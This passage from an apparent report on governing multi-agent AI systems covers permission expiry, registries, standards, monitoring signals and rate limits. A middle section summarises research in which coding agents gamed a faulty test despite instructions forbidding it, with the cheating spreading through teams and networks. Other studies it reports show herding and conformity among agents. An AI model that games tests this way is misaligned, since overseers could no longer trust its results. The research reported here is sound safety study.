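The main objection to expiry is that it can stop an essential service. If an organisation still needs 1,000 agents and their owners miss one renewal in every hundred, ten of those agents would expire in each round of renewals.

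| Length of permission | Needed agents stopped by mistake each year | Average time an abandoned agent keeps its access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 122 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 41 | 45 days |
| 365 days | 10 | About 6 months |

Sending each reminder to a deputy as well as the owner can make short permissions much safer. If the deputy independently misses one reminder in a hundred, mistakes with 90-day permissions fall from 41 a year to about one every two and a half years. In practice, the owner and deputy may both be away or ignore the same automated email, so the improvement would be smaller. The organisation could also limit an agent to read-only access for a week before stopping it, which would give people who depend on it time to complain.

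Renewing 90-day permissions for the 1,000 agents would also take about 4,000 confirmations a year. Busy owners might approve them without looking or write a script to do it, and a script would keep an abandoned agent running indefinitely. Longer periods for low-risk agents would leave owners more time to check the others properly. Renewal dates should also be spread out. During Amazon's 2025 outage, a rush to renew expired leases on servers delayed the recovery.

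### Retiring an agent with unfinished business

Retiring an agent involves more than stopping its program if other agents are waiting for it. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, withdrawing an agent's authority stops it from handing out new work, and the system must define what happens to work already under way. When the agent ends, the system keeps a record of its final state. A replacement program inherits the agent's saved work, permissions and history. A furniture shop that retired its refund agent this way would learn which couriers were still sending reports to that agent.

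*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes an Agent Lifecycle Management protocol for agents that have made contracts. After a small update, an agent would take a shorter set of tests and keep its identity. A large update would require full tests and a new identity, and the agent's contracts would transfer only if everyone involved agreed. A dormant agent would leave the active list, but its history would stay available for investigations.

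The consent rule protects companies from dealing with an agent they never approved, but it also lets them back out of a bad deal. Suppose a supplier has promised 12 monthly deliveries at a fixed price, and market prices rise after the fifth. If the buyer's agent then gets a new model, the supplier could refuse to transfer the contract to the new version and demand more money. The buyer would have a reason to delay the update or describe it as minor. Keeping histories can also conflict with European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The paper presents the protocol as a research goal, and nobody appears to have built or tested it.

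### Registries and the people who control them

A registry could hold all these records in one place. In AgentHub, every version of an agent has a fixed description identified by its hash. Each test result belongs to one version, so an owner can't present an old result as evidence about a new release. A permanent log records when and why a version was deprecated, retired or revoked. The registry stops offering retired and revoked versions to anyone looking for an agent.

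Pautsch and colleagues have tested only the search function. They registered eight agents with overlapping abilities and made 24 requests, each with one best answer. A text search put the right agent first 83 percent of the time and took about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, this fell to 74 percent and a search took 101 seconds. With interviews, the right agent was among the top three slightly more often, but the sample is too small for that to mean much. They did not test whether a registry can spot abandoned agents or spread news of a withdrawal quickly.

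Registries also concentrate power. If most agents use one registry to find partners, its managers can put a company out of business by revoking its agent, by mistake, under pressure or to favour a competitor. Pautsch and colleagues cite research on npm, a registry of JavaScript software, in which a small number of accounts controlled most packages. They also note that removing one tiny npm package, left-pad, disrupted thousands of projects. They leave open who should have authority to revoke an agent.

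Having several registries that copy one another would weaken any single manager's control. But a registry that updates slowly could keep listing an agent that another had withdrawn, creating version skew between the registries. A reasonable compromise would let owners retire their own agents immediately, but require registry managers to publish a reason and offer a quick appeal when they revoke someone else's.

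### Who can enforce the rules

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute divide groups of agents into three tiers by the rules they share. In "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. In "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, for example to join an online marketplace. In "open environments", agents meet on the public internet under no central authority. An organisation can move between tiers by changing where it uses its agents, without changing the agents themselves.

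The table applies these tiers to the rules above.

| Rule | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare versions | It can inspect every agent | The marketplace can require and audit declarations | Each side must check the other's claims |
| Limit version gaps | It can update or stop old agents | The marketplace can exclude them | Each side can only refuse to deal |
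| Retest after changes | It can test all the agents together | Members can share a test site | Each side can test only its own agent |
| Name an owner | It can assign one | Members can name a contact | An agent may have no known owner |
| End permissions | It can withdraw all access | The marketplace can suspend a member | Each side can withdraw only the access it gave |

A model provider can retire the model that an organisation's agents use, so even a single organisation doesn't have full control. In open environments, a company that refuses to deal with outdated agents immediately loses their business, while some of the benefit goes to others those agents might have harmed. Companies will therefore probably refuse outdated agents less often than would be best for everyone.

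For now, most organisations may still be in the tier where enforcement is easiest. Reid and colleagues consulted some Australian and other industry representatives in 2026 and found that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. People who run their own agents at home are an exception, because they can send an agent to deal with company systems without anyone else's approval.

### Official standards in the United States and Europe

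Official work has concentrated on identity and documentation. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper on how organisations could identify software and AI agents and control what they may do. Reliable identities would make it easier to name an agent's owner and end its permissions, but the paper is not binding, and an agent can keep the same identity while its behaviour changes. A separate draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, would let MCP servers offer descriptions of themselves, with optional signatures. Even finished standards can spread slowly, as RFC 7606 did among router manufacturers.

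The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has firmer rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must document the system's version, its relation to earlier versions and how it interacts with other AI systems. They must also have the system assessed again after a substantial modification, unless they planned the change and covered it in the first assessment. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the supporting technical standards were late. Most purchasing or booking agents would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the detailed documentation is for regulators, so another company's agent could not use it to decide whether to accept a message.

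## Monitoring that could warn of failures between agents

Version records show which agents differ, but not whether a difference is about to cause a failure. Monitoring could help predict a failure before an agent goes into use, notice one as it begins, and reconstruct it afterwards. Each of these tasks needs different data, and one company rarely has all of it.

| Task | Data needed | Who has the data | Why others can't see it |
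|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Working copies of the agents that will meet, or realistic imitations | Each agent's owner and the provider of its model | Instructions and negotiating strategies are trade secrets |
| Notice | Times and numbers of messages, versions in use, actions taken | Both sides of each exchange, and any marketplace or payment company between them | Messages contain personal data, and even their timing can reveal who buys from whom |
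| Reconstruct | Logs from every agent involved, with matching identifiers and clocks | Each side has only its own part | Companies fear blame, and nobody may be saving an abandoned agent's logs |

A company that can't get copies of other firms' agents can build imitations and test its own agent against them. Reid and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the company's guesses about how those agents work, and they recommend that members of a marketplace test their agents together. Even joint tests go out of date, since a booking agent that passes with a handful of competitors may face dozens six months later.

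One proposal for reconstructing failures is that each organisation cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organisation to one account of events, though it does not prove that an action happened. Investigators would still have to match the records from different organisations. Matching records was difficult after the Iberian blackout because clocks at different sites showed different times.

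### Agents that behave well alone

Testing one agent alone is much easier than testing several together, but it can miss how the agent behaves among others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task, and forbade them to write code just to satisfy the tests.

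When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted programs that passed the visible tests.

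Another experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

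These warnings worked much better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents still cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted the cheat. Rejected programs also stayed in the file, so other agents could still see them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

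The effect did not always appear. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The agents in each network ran the same fixed version of one model, so updating them would not have prevented the spread.

Groups of agents can also fail when no agent breaks a rule. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked large populations of agents to recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, some songs gained runaway popularity that was less and less related to their appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to this than people in similar experiments, and less able to correct it.

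### A test with four agents can miss what happens with 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied group size in three games where each player gains by being selfish but the group does best if enough players cooperate. They told small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies that favoured either the group or the individual player. Each model then turned its strategies into code, which let the researchers run large groups with little compute.

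The simulation had 512 users, who sometimes copied the model and instructions of a more successful user. The table shows the group's total reward after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible result) to 100 percent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes contributions from half the group | 57% | 23% |
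| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

The rules of the first game help explain the difference. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players, so a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Selfish strategies therefore have a larger advantage in the bigger group, and more users copy them.

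Group size mattered even without copying. In the harvesting game, strategies from Google's model did well in every group of four, whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only about 50 percent even when every player's instructions favoured the group, so a developer who tested only groups of four would have missed the problem.

The players could not communicate, had only two choices and could not rewrite their strategies during a game, so Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) supports the general point with a different game, finding that interaction could create biases absent from single models, and that the effect of adding agents depended on the model and did not grow steadily.

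### Predicting how a group's opinions will change

If group behaviour followed simple laws, a company could predict some failures without running the whole group. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such laws in about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents. Each group discussed a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Every agent chose one of two answers, sent short messages to its neighbours and chose again. The researchers told each agent to trust some neighbours and distrust others.

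Their model comes from the physics of magnets, where each atom tends to line up with those around it. Let *s* be +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The probability that agent *i* next chooses +1 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−h)), where h = g + the sum of w × s over its neighbours

Here *g* is the agent's own leaning, and *w* is a neighbour's influence, which is usually larger for a trusted neighbour. Suppose an agent has no leaning and three trusted neighbours, each with a *w* of 1. If two choose +1 and one chooses −1, *h* is 1 and the agent has a 73 percent chance of choosing +1.

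El and colleagues estimated the influences from some questions and tested the model on others. Their score gave equal weight to opinions that changed and those that didn't. The model scored 75 to 86 percent when predicting the next round. It scored 61 to 77 percent when predicting the whole discussion from only the starting opinions, compared with 53 to 65 percent for a baseline that assumed nobody would change.

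It did better at predicting how often groups would agree, stay split or change sides. On average, its predicted shares were within about 3 percentage points of the real ones for mathematics and 5 for politics. Individual groups were harder to predict because the same agents often reached a different result when the researchers reran them on the same question.

The most realistic experiment let agents reconsider at separate random times, on average once every two rounds, which is closer to how independent agents work. The model correctly predicted 78 to 80 percent of political opinions and 65 to 66 percent of mathematics answers. But most agents did not change their response in any given round, so the model was only one or two percentage points more accurate than assuming that nobody would change.

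The agents also had to answer without working through the problem, and the researchers picked questions on which the agents' answers varied. Purchasing agents that negotiate over price and delivery may not follow the same laws.

### No test with outdated agents

None of these three studies tested old versions of a model against new ones or included an agent that nobody maintained. The random times in *Physics of Agents* were when agents reconsidered an opinion, not when owners updated software. Every agent in that experiment ran GPT-4o-mini. A separate test combined 32 agents using GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the paper's model predicted the next round about as well as before. That is encouraging for mixed groups, but the two language models came from different companies and were both recent.

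In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied the closest substitute for an abandoned agent, a "stubborn" agent that never changed its opinion. They added stubborn agents to groups of 50 ordinary ones. On one topic, 35 stubborn agents turned the group against its usual position, and the group kept its new position after the researchers removed them. On another topic, the group recovered even from 225 stubborn agents.

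An abandoned agent with old instructions might have a similar influence, because it keeps giving the same answer whatever the others do. But 35 stubborn agents made up 41 percent of the enlarged group, and the researchers chose them to oppose the majority. De Marzo and colleagues could roughly predict the tipping point by measuring the agents' tendency to follow the majority and their bias towards one answer. A company could measure both in advance, but only for agents it can test.

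### Signs of trouble among running agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that interactions between agents will increase rapidly and says that their large-scale effects remain uncertain. Tests cannot yet predict those effects well, so operators will also need to monitor for signs of failure. Several of these signs are fairly easy to measure, but each can also have harmless causes.

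| Sign | Possible problem | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of versions widens | More exchanges take place between agents that may interpret messages differently | A planned staged rollout |
| Replies take longer | Agents act on older information and overcorrect | A busy afternoon |
| Agents repeatedly undo each other's actions | Their rules conflict | Routine upkeep, as with most reverts by Wikipedia's bots |
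| Messages suddenly multiply | Agents are stuck in a loop of retries or replies | A popular sale |
| Many agents act alike at once | They share a model or react to the same false signal | A real price cut |

Counting how many agents make the same change at once can help separate coincidence from a shared cause. If 1,000 shopping agents each have a 1 percent chance of changing supplier in a given hour and decide independently, about ten will change, and 50 would be very unlikely by chance. Monitors cannot tell from the count alone whether the cause is a false rumour or a good offer. They also need to know how many independent owners are involved. Reid and colleagues note that security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people.

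### Slower recovery from small shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists have long studied a subtler sign, which they call critical slowing down. A stable system returns to normal quickly after a small shock, but it takes longer to recover as it approaches some kinds of tipping point.

Let *x*(*t*) be how far something is from its normal level at step *t*, such as the number of unfilled orders in a marketplace. In the simplest model,

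x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

The number *a* is the share of the deviation that remains after one step. If *a* is 0.5, half of a shock has gone after one step and three quarters after two. The autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before it, is also *a*. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent from step to step, the variance *V* of *x* must satisfy V = a²V + σ², so

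V = σ² / (1 − a²)

As *a* approaches 1, recovery slows and both measures rise.

| *a* (autocorrelation) | Variance, if σ² is 1 | Steps until half of a shock has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

An operator could therefore look for a rise in both measures in the system's ordinary fluctuations, without having to cause a shock. But with 100 observations, an estimate of *a* is typically off by about 0.06 when the true value is 0.8, so an apparent rise from 0.8 to 0.9 could easily be due to chance. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 500 observations before it and 500 after, and the system would have to stay much the same during each period.

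When agents overcorrect, the variance rises as before near the stability limit, but the autocorrelation falls. In the earlier model of power-grid devices, where *g* is their total response to an error, *a* is 1 − *g* if all of them use current data, so it falls to −1 at the stability limit, *g* = 2. If every device's information is one step old, the autocorrelation is 1/(1 + *g*), which is only 0.5 when the system becomes unstable at *g* = 1. An alarm set to go off when the autocorrelation approaches 1 would miss both failures.

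### False alarms and failures without warning

There is little evidence yet from AI agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) measured autocorrelation in simulated communities of language-model agents that shared limited resources. It was higher in communities whose agents lacked the value of benevolence (0.993) than in the standard communities. But this comparison between communities does not show that autocorrelation would rise in time to warn of a collapse. A population that steadily grows or shrinks also has high autocorrelation, whether or not it is near a tipping point.

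Results from other fields are mixed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method failed in honey bee colonies. It cites earlier work in which similar signals falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice, but also a study of a lake that flickered between two states before changing permanently.

The choice of measurement partly explains such failures. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a complex system can hide the slowing of an unstable part. For example, monitoring only a marketplace's total sales might miss growing swings in deliveries.

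Some systems may give no such warning. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues mathematically that certain systems that amplify their own output lose variety in a sudden jump, with no sharp rise in variance or autocorrelation beforehand. Whether groups of agents belong to this class is unknown. Ordinary software faults can also be sudden, and measuring recovery from small shocks would not have revealed the unused code at Knight Capital.

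### Why a good alarm can usually be wrong

Even a reliable warning sign produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a marketplace checks 100,000 groups of agents a day, and ten of them are about to fail. If its alarm catches 90 percent of failing groups and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones, it will flag nine failing groups and about 1,000 healthy ones each day.

| | About to fail | Healthy | Total |
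|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The alarm is right about 99 percent of groups, but fewer than one in 100 of its warnings is correct. If a warning counted only when a second, equally good alarm also went off, about eight real warnings and ten false ones would remain. This works only if the two alarms' errors are independent, and a holiday sale might set off both.

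An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worthwhile if the response is cheap. If each failure costs $10,000 and briefly slowing a group down prevents it for $5, the marketplace spends about $5,000 a day to save $90,000. If staff must investigate every warning at $200 each, it spends more than $200,000 a day to save the same amount.

Poor calibration can cause many false alarms. In a simulation of 17 agents, *Recursive Governance* tested an alarm for changes in how agents reason. With its threshold set in a common way, the alarm flagged about 90 percent of the normal agents in the highest risk group. The cause was a mismatch in sample sizes, and the false alarms stopped when the researchers set the threshold using the same kind of sample that the alarm would later check.

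### Shared observation points

Agent owners could contribute to a shared archive, as network operators do with internet routes. It could record the time of each exchange, the two agents' identifiers and versions, and whether the exchange succeeded, timed out or was later reversed. It would not need to include the messages' content.

If 10 percent of agents volunteered and agents met at random, the archive would cover 19 percent of exchanges from at least one side, but only 1 percent from both. Abandoned agents would not have to take part to be reported. An abandoned agent that dealt with 20 others would have an 88 percent chance of meeting at least one volunteer, which could report that the agent was running an old version.

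Several kinds of organisation could run such a point:

- A marketplace can require its members to report, but sees nothing outside its own site.
- A model provider can see activity from agents whose owners have forgotten them, but only those that use its models, and it has to protect its customers' data.
- A payment company sees purchases but not the negotiations before them.
- An independent non-profit could combine data from all three, as internet address registries do for routes, but would need funding and the companies' trust.

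Agent records are more sensitive than internet routes, which networks announce so that others can use them. Publishing only daily totals would protect trade secrets better, but would be too slow to stop a failure that spreads in minutes. The operator could instead keep recent records private and warn the companies concerned. Reid and colleagues say that methods for combining partial data from volunteers are at an early stage, and that nobody yet has the job of running such a system on the open internet.

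### Incident reports that can identify a cause

A failure that passes through several companies may be visible in only one of them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations in a shared marketplace be required to tell one another about incidents. The marketplace could collect the reports, and national cybersecurity teams could do so for agents that interact elsewhere.

To show whether outdated agents were responsible for a failure, a report would need each agent's version, the date of its last change, whether it had an active owner, and whether the failure recurred when the versions matched. Knowing how common old versions were in normal use would also help. If 40 percent of all exchanges involved an outdated agent, about 20 of 50 reported failures would be expected to involve one even if outdated versions had no effect on the failure rate.

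Companies have reasons not to report failures, since a report may embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. Confidential reporting would help, but it would also prevent outside researchers from checking the conclusions drawn from the reports. Harmless surprises are also worth reporting, because they are more common than serious failures and may have the same causes.

### Automatic limits

Some failures will happen too fast for any report to help. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how often an agent acts, how much it spends and how often it uses its tools, but acknowledge that the limits are hard to choose. Suppose two agents get stuck thanking each other, and each sends a message every two seconds. If an agent rarely needs to send one partner more than ten messages an hour, a limit of 30 an hour would end the loop after a minute without affecting normal business. That limit would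 not stop 1,000 agents from sending five messages each to the same supplier, so the supplier would also need a limit on its total traffic.

They also propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its action, to slow runaway reactions and give people time to intervene. A delay can have the opposite effect if agents then act on old information, as the two shelf-restocking agents did when they used yesterday's count. Agents would have to check their information again after the delay. Limiting the size of each correction is safer. If the restocking agents each corrected 40 percent of the shortage instead of 60, the stock level would stabilize even with yesterday's count.

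Stopping agents across several platforms would be much harder than pausing one market on an exchange. The operators have no agreed way to act together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect a company that halted other firms' business because of a false alarm. A company can limit its own dealings with agents without such an agreement. These limits are also the most practical protection against an abandoned agent, because its model provider, payment company or trading partners can set them when its owner will not.
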